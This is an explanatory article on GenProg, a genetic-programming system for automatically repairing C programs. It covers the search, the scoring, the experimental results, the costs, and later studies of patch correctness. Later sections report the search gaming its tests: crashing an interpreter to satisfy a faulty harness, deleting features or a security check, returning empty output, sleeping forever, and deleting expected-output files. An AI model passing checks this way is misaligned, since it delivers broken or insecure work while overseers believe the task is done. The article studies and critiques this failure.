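# GenProg and automated program repair by genetic programming

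## How GenProg searches for a repair

GenProg is a research system that automatically repairs bugs in C programs. Given a buggy program's source code and a set of tests, it searches for a patch (a set of edits to the source code) that makes the program pass every test. The tests that the buggy program already passes, called positive tests, represent behaviour that the repair must keep. The tests that it fails, called negative tests, demonstrate the bug. GenProg does not need a formal specification of the program or annotations in its code.

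Generate-and-validate repair produces many candidate patches and accepts one that passes the tests. GenProg produces its candidates by genetic programming, a search method that keeps a population of programs, or of edits to a program, gives each a fitness score, and builds the next generation by varying and recombining those that score well. A patch is plausible if the patched program gives the right output on every test used in the search. To be correct, it must also remove the bug and keep the intended behaviour, including behaviour the tests don't cover. Further searching against the same tests cannot show whether a plausible patch is correct.

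Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest, of the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico, presented the method in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* at the 2009 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). Arcuri had already proposed repairing bugs this way and tried it on a hand-coded bubble sort, but Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, knew of no earlier reported results on real programs with real bugs. ICSE's *Awards* page for 2009 lists the ICSE paper as a Distinguished Paper and as winner of the Manfred Paul Award. The Humies (2009), a competition for results of evolutionary computation that rival human work, gave the project gold. Ten years later, ICSE (2019) named the paper the most influential of the 2009 conference.

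The 2012 journal article *GenProg*, by the same four people, is the fullest account of the first version and explains that the name is short for Genetic Program Repair. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, published the same year by Le Goues, Michael Dewey-Vogt, Forrest and Weimer, introduced a reworked algorithm and reported repairs for 55 of 105 real bugs.

### A bug in Euclid's algorithm

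Weimer and colleagues explain the method on a short C function, gcd, which computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. The table below shows the function's body, the lines that each of two tests runs, and the weight that GenProg gives to each statement (explained below).

| Line | Code | Runs on gcd(0,55)? | Runs on gcd(1071,1029)? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
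| 3 | `if (a == 0) {` | yes | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | `printf("%d", b);` | yes | no | 1.0 |
| 5 | `}` | yes | no | – |
| 6 | `while (b != 0)` | yes | yes | 0.01 |
| 7 | `if (a > b)` | yes | yes | 0.01 |
| 8 | `a = a - b;` | no | yes | 0 |
| 9 | `else` | yes | yes | – |
| 10 | `b = b - a;` | yes | yes | 0.01 |
| 11 | `printf("%d", a);` | no | yes | 0 |
| 12 | `exit(0);` | no | yes | 0 |

The function correctly prints 21 for gcd(1071,1029). For gcd(0,55), line 4 correctly prints 55, but the program then enters an endless loop. The loop starts because b is not zero, and line 10 subtracts a from b because a is not greater than b. Since a is zero, b stays at 55 and the loop never ends. So gcd(0,55) is the negative test, and the test harness (the scripts that run the tests and report whether each one passed) needs a time limit to detect the failure.

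GenProg requires a repair to pass the positive tests as well as the negative test, because a wrong program can easily pass the negative test alone. For example, a function that just prints b and exits passes gcd(0,55), but the positive test gcd(1071,1029) rules it out because it prints 1029 instead of 21. In larger programs, too, the search sometimes removed a feature that no positive test covered.

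The table also shows that lines 4 and 5 run on the failing test but not on the passing one, so GenProg concentrates its edits there. This is a crude form of fault localization, which means estimating from test runs which statements are likely to contain the bug. It uses only which statements ran, but it greatly narrows the search. In the Tetris game atris, one of the early test programs, Forrest and colleagues count 8,068 statements, of which 34 run on the failing test and on none of the passing ones.

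### The 2009 algorithm

In the first version of GenProg, each candidate is a whole program, stored as an abstract syntax tree and a weighted path. The tree is the form in which compilers hold source code. An `if` statement, for example, is a node, and the statements inside it are its children. The weighted path lists the statements that the original program runs on the negative test, in order of first visit, and gives each a weight. A statement that runs only on the negative test gets 1.0, and one that also runs on some positive test gets 0.01. If the first round of search finds no repair, GenProg starts a second round with zero in place of 0.01. GenProg edits only statements on the path, but it may copy statements from elsewhere in the program.

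GenProg edits whole statements. It can delete line 10 of gcd, but it can't turn `a > b` into `a >= b`, because that would change only part of an expression. It also doesn't edit declarations of variables or data types. These limits keep the search space manageable but rule out some ordinary fixes.

The search starts from 40 mutated copies of the buggy program and then repeats a cycle, for at most ten generations per round:

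- Compile every candidate, run the tests, and compute its fitness. A candidate that does not compile scores zero.
- Throw out the zeros and draw half a population from the rest, with each candidate's chance proportional to its fitness.
- Cross the chosen candidates over and keep both the parents and their offspring.
- Mutate every candidate, and begin again.

GenProg mutates each statement on the weighted path with a probability equal to the statement's weight times a global mutation rate, which is 0.06 in the first round. In gcd, line 4 therefore has a 6% chance of changing in each candidate and generation, and lines 3, 6, 7 and 10 each have a 0.06% chance. To change a statement, GenProg deletes it, inserts another statement after it, or swaps it with another statement, each with equal probability. It takes the other statement from anywhere in the same program and never writes a new one.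 GenProg can repair gcd because `exit(0);` is already on line 12, and inserting a copy after line 4 makes the program end once it has printed 55.

The search needs the weights. When Weimer and colleagues ran it without the weighting from positive tests, it failed on gcd every time.

In most genetic programming, crossover exchanges pieces between two promising candidates, but here GenProg crossed each candidate with the original buggy program. It picked a random cut point along the weighted path and exchanged the statements on one side of it, each with a probability equal to its weight. Forrest and colleagues explain that some mutations do irreparable damage, and crossing back to the original can recover what the program used to do. They also compared this method with ordinary crossover on eleven programs, and neither was better overall. Crossing back found a repair for gcd in 54% of trials,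 compared with 24% for ordinary crossover, but for the code formatter indent it found one in 7%, compared with 34%. One explanation they offer is that crossover contributed too little for the choice to matter, and they were struck by how little searching a repair took.

### Scoring the candidates

The fitness formula is a weighted count of the tests passed:

fitness = 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed)

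For gcd there were five positive tests and one negative test. The buggy program passes the five and fails the one, so it scores 5. A full repair scores 5 + 10 = 15, the maximum, and the search stops there. A candidate that passes only the negative test scores 10, as would the function that prints b and exits if it failed all five positive tests. Because selection is proportional to fitness, such a candidate is twice as likely as the original program to become a parent of the next generation, even though the original has only one defect.

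The 2009 experiments used between two and six positive tests per program, so any candidate that passed the negative test outscored the original, even if it failed every positive test. In the journal article, Le Goues and colleagues say that they chose the weights by intuition, to make the search emphasize the fault, and that more precise weights are possible.

Scoring a broken program above the original is not obviously a mistake. The search returns only a candidate with the maximum score, so a broken program can be a parent but never the final repair, provided that the positive tests cover what it has lost. Broken programs can also lead to a repair. Forrest and colleagues traced one such case in the date code of Microsoft's Zune music player, which froze on the last day of 2008 because a loop did not end on the last day of a leap year. They used two negative and five positive tests. In the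 first generation, one candidate acquired two stray insertions that made it pass one negative test and only one positive test. Under the formula it scored 11, against the original's 5. It survived unchanged for several generations, until further edits in the sixth produced a program that passed every test.

They also ran the Zune search with 24 equally weighted tests and averaged the results over 70 trials. In every generation, the average candidate was less fit than the original buggy program, so the search reaches a repair by losing fitness and then regaining it.

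Weimer and colleagues recommend running the thousands of randomly edited programs in a virtual machine or similar sandbox, since a program that removes a temporary file could in theory mutate into one that deletes every file on the disk.

### Trimming the patch

The first candidate to pass all the tests usually contains unnecessary edits. In the gcd example, it inserts `exit(0);` and then `a = a - b;` after line 4. The subtraction never runs because the program has already exited, but a developer reviewing the patch would wonder why it is there.

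GenProg removes such leftovers by delta debugging, which here means shrinking the set of changes while the program still passes every test. GenProg compares the syntax trees of the repaired and the original program and lists the differences as separate edits. It then tries removing half of them at a time, then a quarter, and so on down to single edits. In the gcd example, the program passes all six tests with only `exit(0);` inserted, so GenProg drops the subtraction. Removing `exit(0);` as well would restore the buggy program, so that line stays, and the final patch is one inserted statement.

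The minimized patch is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining edit makes some test fail. A smaller patch may still exist, because checking every combination of edits would be impractical. For the Unix dictionary tool `look`, the first repair had 32 edits, which have more than four billion subsets. Delta debugging reduced it to an 11-line patch in ten evaluations. Minimization uses the same tests as before, so it discards any edit that matters only for behaviour that no test covers.

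### What changed in 2012

The 2009 design needed too much memory for large programs. Le Goues and colleagues wanted to run it on rented cloud machines with 1.7 gigabytes of memory, but for at least 36 of their 105 bugs, a population of 40 to 80 syntax trees was too big. Nearly all of that memory held identical copies of code that no candidate had changed, so they stored each candidate as a list of edits to the original program. In this form, the gcd repair is a single edit that inserts a copy of line 12 after line 4. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe the edit list as the more enduring design choice, and consider many other details of the algorithm less important than the proof that such repair could work at all.

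The location weights became 1.0 for statements that run only on negative tests, 0.1 for those that run on both kinds, and 0 for those that no test reaches. Each candidate now received exactly one mutation per generation, at a location chosen at random according to the weights. In gcd, line 4 would have 1.0 of the total weight of 1.4, so it would receive about 71% of the edits. This weighting suits gcd, but in a companion paper, *Representations and Operators for Improving Evolutionary Software Repair*, Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest (2012) found that successful patches had modified 1.85 statements that also ran on positive tests for every one that ran only on negative tests. They called the assumption behind the ten-to-one weighting "flawed". With equal weights, the success rate on a subset of the bugs rose from 62% to just under 70%, and GenProg repaired one bug that it had failed to repair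 with the default setting.

Inserted code now also had to be run by at least one test and use only variables in scope at its destination. Under the old rule, an average of 32% of candidates failed to compile, often because a copied statement used a variable that did not exist at its new location. With the scope rule, fewer than 10% failed. These figures come from different sets of programs, so they are only loosely comparable. In the companion paper's controlled comparison on the ten programs from 2009, the scope check raised the success rate by about a fifth, whether the candidates were edit lists or whole trees.

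The swap operation was dropped in favor of replace, which deletes a statement and puts a copy of another in its place, because swaps had appeared in successful repairs up to ten times less often than the other operations. The change seems not to have mattered much. When Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest put swap back, the results did not differ significantly.

The new crossover, which suited the edit lists, joins two parents' lists end to end and then drops each edit with probability one half. A child can therefore inherit two edits to the same statement, one from each parent, which the old method did not allow. This is the only change that the companion paper gives evidence against. On bugs whose repairs took several edits, the new crossover succeeded in 61% of trials and needed 163 fitness evaluations on average. One-point crossover, which joins the front of one list to the back of the other,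 succeeded in 65% and needed 118 evaluations. Searching without crossover needed the fewest evaluations, 82, but had the lowest success rate, 54%.

Finally, GenProg began to estimate fitness from a sample of the tests. One of the programs, the interpreter for the web language PHP, had 8,471 tests, far too many to run on every candidate. GenProg therefore ran all the negative tests and a new random tenth of the positive ones each time, and ran the full suite only on candidates that passed every test in their sample. Genetic programming tolerates noisy scores well, so the computation saved outweighs the harm from sampling. A candidate that breaks a single positive test will pass its sample nine times out of ten, but the full suite then catches it.

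The weight of a negative test in the new score is unclear because two papers describe it differently. Le Goues and colleagues write that negative tests count twice as much as positive ones. In the companion paper, they count twice as much as all the positive tests combined. With one negative test and a sample of 800 positive ones, passing the negative test adds either 2 points or 1,600. Under the first weighting, a candidate that fixes the bug but fails three positive tests ranks below the original program. Under the second, the search still favors candidates that fix the bug but break much of the rest of the program, as it did with the old score.

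### Does a program contain its own repair?

GenProg's search is based on the assumption that the code needed for a repair already exists somewhere in the program. Le Goues and colleagues described this as the intuition that "programs contain the seeds of their own repairs", and researchers now call it the plastic surgery hypothesis. The reasoning is that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably remembered it in another. For example, the small web server nullhttpd used the content length in a client's request without checking it, so a negative number could overflow a buffer. Another function in the same server copied such data only after checking that the length was above zero, and GenProg's patch sent requests to that function instead.

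*Do the Fix Ingredients Already Exist?* (Martinez, Weimer and Monperrus, 2014) measured how often this holds in the version histories of six open-source Java projects. Of 16,071 commits (recorded changes to the code), 7,076 added executable code. In 3% to 17% of those commits, depending on the project, every added line had already appeared in some earlier commit. In 31% to 52%, every added token, such as a variable name or an operator, had already appeared.

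Martinez and colleagues conclude that the assumption is valid, which seems generous. GenProg copies whole statements, which are much closer to lines than to tokens, so the lower, line-level range is more relevant. A system could benefit from the higher, token-level range only by building new statements from existing tokens, which would mean searching far more combinations. The count also includes code that developers had deleted by the time of the commit, whereas GenProg can copy only code that is still in the program.

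Other features of the study could lead it to understate how often existing code contains the ingredients for a repair. It covers all commits, including many that add features. Bug fixes, which the study leaves to future work, tend to be smaller, and small commits are more likely to contain nothing new. The study also leaves out commits that only delete code, which GenProg can do without any ingredients. The most useful finding in practice may be that, at the level of lines, most of the reusable commits drew on code from the same file. For the logging library log4j, searching only the same file would cut the pool of lines from 43,313 to a median of 57.

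A repair tool may also be unable to construct a fix even when the program already contains the code for it. *Estimating the Potential of Program Repair Search Spaces with Commit Analysis* (2020) distinguishes measuring how much of a commit is old code from checking whether the commit lies in the space that a given tool searches. However, GenProg does not have to find the developers' own fix. For 33 of the 105 bugs in the 2012 study, the human patch went beyond statement-level edits, for instance by introducing a new global variable, which GenProg cannot do. GenProg still reported a repair for 11 of them, in some cases by storing an intermediate result in an existing variable.

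## Running it on real bugs: success rate and cost

### The first experiments

Weimer and colleagues tried the 2009 version of GenProg on ten C programs totaling 63,249 lines. Most were Unix utilities that crashed or hung on random input. Each program had one negative test. GenProg ran 100 trials per program, each with different random choices, and repaired every program in at least some trials. A successful trial took 184.7 seconds on average and scored about 37 candidates. Running the tests took 54% of that time, and compiling took another 30%.

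The average success rate was 59%, but most programs had rates far above or below that. GenProg succeeded in at least 97% of trials on four programs, including 100% on the text tool uniq, and in 7% or fewer on three. The lowest rate was 5%, for flex, which generates text scanners. Success rates differed little by kind of bug, averaging 54% for infinite loops and 61% for buffer overruns. They depended more on the length of the weighted path, which is roughly the number of statements that run only on the negative test. The path length was 3,837 for flex and 82 for uniq. Path length doesn't fully explain the results, since GenProg failed in almost half the trials on gcd, which had a path length of just 1.3.

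A low success rate matters less when trials can run in parallel. If each trial has a 5% chance of success, ten independent trials have a 40% chance of at least one success. But failed trials still use computing time, which the 184.7-second figure excludes.

In the 2012 journal article, Le Goues and colleagues extended the tests to 16 programs and eight classes of defect, including integer overflows and a denial-of-service bug. GenProg succeeded in 77% of trials, and the successful trials took 357 seconds on average. The programs had 1.25 million lines in total, but GenProg worked on only 120,000 of them. For some of the larger programs, the researchers gave it only the file or module where the bug appeared.

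They also claimed that the patches fix the underlying defect without seriously degrading the program. To check this for three web programs, they sent each one 100,000 random requests and ten variants of the original attack. The patched programs still handled every request that the originals had handled, and they defeated every variant. The web server lighttpd had been vulnerable to nine of its ten variants before the patch.

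This is better evidence that the patches cause no new crashes than that they preserve features. The patch for the PHP interpreter disabled single-character replacement in strings, and it still passed. Le Goues and colleagues knew about this loss. When they replayed a day's traffic to a room-booking system written in PHP, the patch barely affected the system, but they accepted that the patch could do harm elsewhere.

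### Drawing 105 bugs from version histories

For their 2012 ICSE study, Le Goues and colleagues wanted bugs they had not picked by hand. They looked for programs with at least 50,000 lines of C, ten usable tests and 300 recorded versions, and found eight that met all their conditions. They ran each program's test suite from May 2011 on its older versions. If a later version passed every test that an earlier one had passed, plus some that the earlier one had failed, they counted the change as a bug fix. They used the earlier version as the buggy program and the newly passing tests as the negative tests. They took at most 45 bugs from any one program.

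This procedure makes it hard to select only easy bugs, and it guarantees that developers cared enough about each one to fix it. But it counts any change that makes new tests pass as a bug fix. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, judged that 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes to functionality, not bug fixes. The procedure also gives GenProg tests that developers may have written only after fixing the bug.

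GenProg ran ten trials in parallel for each bug, on machines rented from Amazon. Each trial used the same population size and generation limit as in 2009, and also stopped after 12 hours or as soon as another trial found a repair. The table shows the results Le Goues and colleagues reported. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below, in which GenProg received hints about the repair.

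| Program | Bugs | Repaired | Average cost, repaired bug | Average cost, unrepaired bug | Repaired with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fbc (Basic compiler) | 3 | 1 | $4.08 | $5.56 | 2 |
| gmp (arithmetic library) | 2 | 1 | $0.44 | $6.61 | 2 |
| gzip (compression) | 5 | 1 | $0.30 | $3.04 | 4 |
| libtiff (image library) | 24 | 17 | $0.04 | $5.04 | 19 |
| lighttpd (web server) | 9 | 5 | $0.25 | $7.25 | 6 |
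| php (interpreter) | 44 | 28 | $0.62 | $8.80 | 33 |
| python (interpreter) | 11 | 1 | $0.16 | $8.80 | 2 |
| wireshark (network analyzer) | 7 | 1 | $0.17 | $8.80 | 3 |
| Total | 105 | 55 | | | 71 |

GenProg's reported repair rate is 55 of 105 bugs, or 52%, although Qi and colleagues later found that most of the reported patches were not even plausible. The rate also depends heavily on two programs, php and libtiff, which accounted for 45 of the 55 repairs. GenProg repaired 66% of their bugs but only 27% of the bugs in the other six programs, so a different mix of programs could easily have given a much lower rate.

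### What a repair cost

A rented machine cost $0.074 per hour. The fbc repair took 5.52 hours on ten machines, so it cost 5.52 × 10 × $0.074 = $4.08. All 105 attempts, including the failed ones, cost $403, or $7.32 for each of the 55 repairs.

Nearly all of that money went to failed searches. Based on the averages in the table, the 55 successful searches cost about $24 in total, or 44 cents each, and the 50 unsuccessful ones cost about $376. Successful searches took 36 minutes of computing on average, so a limit well below 12 hours would have lowered the cost per repair, but it would have missed slow repairs such as the one for fbc. *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013) reports that longer runs repaired at least six more of the 105 bugs.

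The $7.32 covers only computing. Le Goues and colleagues point out that someone may have to write the failing test, and that developers must review the patch. Qi and colleagues add that the developer has to tell GenProg which source file to patch, which takes some knowledge of where the bug is.

Le Goues and colleagues compared GenProg's costs with those of the backup service Tarsnap, which paid outsiders $1,265 over four months for fixes to its code, or $17 for each fix that was more than a spelling or style correction. When Dewey-Vogt, Forrest and colleagues entered the work for a Humies award, they put GenProg's cost at about a third of Tarsnap's, but they gave Tarsnap's total as $1,625, apparently because two digits were swapped. With the ICSE study's total of $1,265, GenProg's cost is 43% of Tarsnap's. Neither ratio is a fair comparison, because Tarsnap's developers had checked the fixes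 they paid for, while nobody had reviewed most of GenProg's patches.

The comparison with human repair times is just as indirect. None of the eight projects recorded the effort spent on each bug, so Le Goues and colleagues used 567 issues from the Java project JBoss, which took people a median of 5 hours and a mean of 15.3. Robert O'Callahan, a lead engineer at Mozilla, told them their costs would be "incredibly cheap if it carried over to our project", but warned that a fix has to be the right one.

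### Which bugs it repaired

Le Goues and colleagues looked for features of a bug that predict whether GenProg repairs it, and found only modest correlations (0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The strongest, 0.38, was with whether the developers had fixed the bug using only whole-statement edits. GenProg repaired 61% of the bugs they had fixed this way and a third of the others. It was less likely to succeed when fault localization left more statements to consider (−0.36) and when the developers had changed more files (−0.29).

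Searches tended to be shorter when there were more statements to copy from (a correlation of −0.42), which is surprising because a larger pool gives the search more to try. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that a larger pool may contain more ways to write the same fix. For example, a program can set x to zero without containing the statement `x=0;`.

They found no significant relation between GenProg's success on a bug and the bug's severity, the time people took to fix it or the length of their patch. They took this as a sign that GenProg can repair more than trivial bugs. The evidence on severity is thin because only 28 of the bugs had severity ratings and none was rated below "normal", so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

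In the experiment with hints, GenProg could use the locations and code from the developers' own fixes. The number of repaired bugs rose from 55 to 71, leaving 34 unrepaired, and the time to a first repair halved. Better localization would clearly help, but a developer who had not yet solved the bug could hardly mark the locations as well, so 71 is closer to an upper limit for this kind of edit than to a realistic result.

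### Does the evolution help?

Genetic programming can guide a search only if the fitness score rises as candidates get closer to a repair. Qi and colleagues argue that for these bugs it mostly does not. Most of the 105 bugs have a single negative test, so the buggy program already passes every test but one. If a repair needs two edits, a candidate with only one of them usually still fails the negative test and scores no better than the original program. It may even score worse, since adding a lock without the matching unlock, for example, can make a program freeze. Giving the negative test more weight raises the score for passing it but gives no credit for partial progress, so genetic search can turn into random search.

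The argument still allows a search to reach a repair through a broken program that passes the negative test, as in the Zune example, but the searches may have been too short for this to matter much. In the companion paper on operators, Le Goues and colleagues found that a successful search with the default settings scored 68 candidates on average. Even for bugs that GenProg repaired in fewer than half of its trials, the average was 107, or less than three populations of 40.

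That paper also tested which settings work best. Deletion was the most useful kind of edit and insertion the least. Making deletions and replacements more likely raised GenProg's success rate on the hard bugs from 25% to 34%. Combined with more even location weights and one-point crossover, this change let GenProg repair 60 of the 105 bugs instead of 55 and shortened searches on the harder bugs by 17% to 43%. The five extra repairs are a modest gain, given that running the search for longer added at least six.

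The study compares versions of genetic search with one another, so it cannot show that genetic search beats random search. Its nearest test of this is the trials without crossover, which succeeded less often on repairs with several edits. The search in those trials still selected the fitter candidates and built on them, so the trials test only the effect of crossover.

Qi, Mao and colleagues compared GenProg directly with RSRepair, also called TrpAutoRepair, which replaces genetic programming with random search. RSRepair tried fewer patches and ran fewer tests than GenProg on 23 of 24 bugs. The patch count is more informative, because RSRepair would run fewer tests even if it guessed no better. Random search needs no fitness score, so it can drop a candidate at the first failed test. All 24 bugs were among the 55 that GenProg had reportedly repaired, so the comparison provides little evidence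 about whether evolution could repair harder bugs that random search cannot. It does suggest that evolution was unnecessary for many of the reported repairs.

Two of GenProg's creators reached a similar result with a search that makes no random choices at all. Weimer, Fry and Forrest (2013), in *Leveraging Program Equivalence for Adaptive Program Repair*, presented AE, which works as follows:

- List every possible single deletion or insertion at the suspect locations.
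- Skip any edit that provably has the same effect as an earlier one, such as inserting a second copy of an identical statement. This shrank the list by 88%.
- Test each remaining candidate, starting with the test that has failed most often so far, and discard the candidate at the first failure.

AE, which tries only single edits, repaired 53 of the 105 bugs with half of GenProg's maximum computing time. These included 45 of the 55 bugs GenProg repaired, so most of GenProg's repairs did not require building up several edits over generations. GenProg repaired only 37 bugs when limited to one generation, but it also tried far fewer candidates, so this doesn't show that the other repairs needed evolution.

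On the 45 bugs that both AE and GenProg repaired, AE needed the equivalent of 186 runs of a full test suite and cost $4.40, while GenProg needed 3,253 and cost $14.78. One bug, in fbc, distorts these totals because it accounts for 1,953 of GenProg's runs and $5.40 of its cost. Without it, AE still needed only about a seventh as many test runs as GenProg and cost slightly less than half as much.

AE's advantage came from running far fewer tests per candidate. On 20 php bugs, it tried 3,099 candidates to GenProg's 700, but ran about 163,000 individual tests to GenProg's 1.9 million. GenProg's way of choosing candidates therefore helped it find repairs in fewer tries, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fitness from that of its other biases in where and how it edits.

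A gzip bug that only AE repaired shows how much speed can matter. Only 46 of GenProg's 75,905 possible single edits passed the tests. GenProg tried about 650 candidates an hour and ran out of time. AE had cut the list to 17,655 and tried about 5,500 an hour, so it found a repair even though it went through 85% of the list first.

GenProg's search is based on the assumption that the candidates passing the most tests are the best ones to edit further. Weimer and colleagues write that "no explanation has been offered for why it might hold" and suggest that a search might do better to favor parts of the program it has not yet explored.

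## Checking whether a patch is correct

Weimer and colleagues reported in 2009 that some of GenProg's patches passed every test by removing a feature. The code formatter indent looped forever on some comments, and GenProg's patch removed the code that handles C-style comments. The game atris overflowed a buffer while building the path to a player's preferences file. GenProg removed that step, which left every player with the default settings.

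Weimer and colleagues also repaired the web server nullhttpd both with and without a test for POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. With the test, the patched server still handled these requests. Without it, the server answered every POST request with an error. They thought this was reasonable for a quick fix, and suggested that a user who needed a lost feature could add a test for it and run the search again.

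A passing result is not enough to show that a patch is correct. Evaluators first need to check that the test harness reports results truthfully. If it does, a patch that passes is plausible, but they still need to check whether it is correct. Qi and colleagues found no earlier study that had systematically checked GenProg's patches for correctness, so they did this in 2015.

### Does the harness report the truth?

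Qi and colleagues could check GenProg's patches because the patches, tests and code were public. They applied each of the 414 patches from the 2012 study, ran the patched programs on the test inputs and compared the results with the correct output. Only 110 patches were plausible, meaning they produced the correct output for every test input, and only 5 were correct.

| | php | libtiff | Other six programs | Total |
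|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 44 | 24 | 37 | 105 |
| Bugs reported as repaired | 28 | 17 | 10 | 55 |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 5 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Patches reported | 196 | 155 | 63 | 414 |
| Plausible patches | 29 | 18 | 63 | 110 |
| Correct patches | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

All 304 implausible patches were for php and libtiff, which accounted for most of the reported repairs. GenProg produced plausible patches for 12% of the bugs in those two programs, compared with 27% of the bugs in the other six.

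The php fault was in GenProg's own harness. The php developers wrote their test script in PHP, and the harness ran it on the patched PHP interpreter, so a patch that broke the interpreter could also break the test script. The harness accepted a patch if the script's exit code (the number a program returns when it ends) was zero. But it read the exit code in a way that also gave zero when the interpreter crashed, so a patch could pass a test by crashing the interpreter. A patch could also make the script exit with zero after a test had failed.

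For libtiff, the fault was in the test scripts, which Qi and colleagues believe the library's developers wrote. Of the 78 scripts, 73 checked only that libtiff's tools returned exit code zero, so a patched tool could write the wrong image and still pass. Such a check may be good enough for developers, who are trying to write correct code, but a search will accept any patch that passes.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes co-written by Weimer, Forrest and many others, gives two more examples. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another project, the tests limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

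Some of these faults are easy to detect before a search begins. Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, expanded the original 105 bugs to 185 and set conditions for each one:

- The buggy program passes every positive test and fails every negative test.
- The developers' repaired version passes all of them.
- A program that does something plainly useless, such as crashing on launch, passes none.
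- The results stay the same over 100 runs, and do not depend on the order in which tests or candidates run.

One candidate patch can distort the scores of those tested after it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment, without naming the repair system, in which a candidate deleted the files containing the expected output. With nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. A candidate that leaves damaged files behind can also make every later candidate fail. Restoring a clean copy of the test environment before each run prevents both problems.

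### What the plausible patches did

Researchers call a plausible patch that is not correct an overfitting patch, because it fits the tests used in the search but not the behaviour those tests are meant to check. Of the 110 plausible patches, 105 were overfitting patches. Qi and colleagues backed each negative verdict with a test that the patched program failed, so these verdicts did not rest on opinion alone. When they had to write a new test, they confirmed that the developers' version passed it.

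They also found that 104 of the 110 patches were equivalent to a single functionality deletion, a change that removes code or skips it. Some looked complicated but had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`. Usually, a negative test exercised a faulty feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made every test pass.

One of GenProg's libtiff patches removed a check against integer overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The check sometimes wrongly rejected valid input. GenProg removed it because one test exposed this error and no test supplied input that the check should reject. The patch brought back a known security hole from an earlier version, through which a remote attacker could run their own code. GenProg's patch for fbc similarly removed an overcautious check that had been preventing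 a buffer overflow.

Some incorrect patches were less harmful. Two removed code that frees memory. This usually causes a leak but can keep a program running, and human developers sometimes do it too. Another patch let the web server lighttpd start despite an unknown setting in its configuration file.

Human review may not catch harmful patches. In an earlier experiment by Fry, Landau and Weimer, developers answered maintenance questions about code with GenProg patches as accurately as about code with human patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues saw no indication that any of the developers had noticed that patches were wrong. But the questions were about understanding the code, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well reviewers find mistakes when looking for them.

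### Do stronger tests help?

Qi and colleagues also tried the remedy that Weimer and colleagues had suggested in 2009. They corrected the harness, made the libtiff scripts examine the images, and added tests to expose the faults in the overfitting patches. Then they reran every search that had returned an incorrect patch, using the same random seed. GenProg returned 13 new patches, all incorrect, for two of the bugs. After they added tests against those too, it returned no patches.

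Getting no patch is better than getting one that opens a security hole, but the bugs remained. A comparison with SPR, a later repair system by two of the same researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, suggests that there were hardly any correct patches for GenProg to find, rather than that its search was too weak to find them. The patches that SPR can construct include correct ones for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg can construct only 3 of those. GenProg may be able to construct correct patches that SPR cannot, so its total could be higher than 3. Still, the comparison suggests that better tests or a longer search would have helped little without new kinds of edits.

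A repair system with a wider choice of edits still has to pick the right patch. For 12 of its 20 bugs, the first patch SPR found that passed the tests was correct. Long and Rinard's next system, Prophet, learned what successful human patches look like, which is information the tests do not contain, and tried similar candidates first. This raised the number to 14.

### Kali, which only deletes

Since nearly all the plausible patches amounted to deletions, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that does nothing else. It takes the 500 most suspicious statements in the program and tries three changes, in this order:

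1. Force an `if` statement always to take the same branch.
2. Insert a `return` before a statement, so that the function ends early.
3. Remove a statement, along with any statements inside it.

Kali accepts any plausible patch. It makes no random choices, uses no fitness score and copies no code. For the bugs where it found a plausible patch, it had fewer than 1,700 candidates to consider, compared with tens of thousands for the older systems. It also did not need to be told which source file to patch.

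Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3. The deterministic search AE had the same totals, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. On these bugs, copying code and evolving combinations of edits gave GenProg no advantage over Kali's plain deletion. Many of the "repairs" counted in experiments that compared versions of GenProg, or compared it with AE and random search, were also implausible, so those experiments measured which method satisfied a faulty harness soonest.

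Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali's patches as clues to where a bug is, rather than as repairs. Of its 24 plausible but incorrect patches, 13 changed a line that the developers' fix also changed, and another 5 changed the same function. A deletion that passes every test is also a sign that the tests don't protect the deleted code, so running a tool like Kali first is an easy way to find out how far to trust a test suite.

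### The cost of a correct patch

The 2012 study cost $403 and reported 55 repairs, or $7.32 per bug. Only 18 bugs had a plausible patch, which raises the cost to about $22 per bug, and only 2 had a correct patch, which raises it to about $202. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) still gives $8 as the cost of fixing one real defect.

The new figures combine the total cost from one paper with the patch counts from another, so they are not what GenProg would have cost with a sound harness. For 37 bugs, the search stopped at an implausible patch, where a sound harness would have let it continue. If all of those searches had then failed, each at the average cost of a failed search on the same program, the total would have been about $660, or roughly $37 per bug with a plausible patch and $330 per bug with a correct one. Some of the searches might instead have found a better patch.

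Reviewing the patches would add to these costs, since a developer who checked patches for all 18 bugs would find a correct one for only 2.

### Judging patches with held-out tests

Qi and colleagues examined patches by hand, which is slow. A faster method is to keep some tests out of the search and use them only to judge the patches it produces. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) did this with GenProg on a large scale in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* Le Goues, one of the four researchers, was a creator of GenProg.

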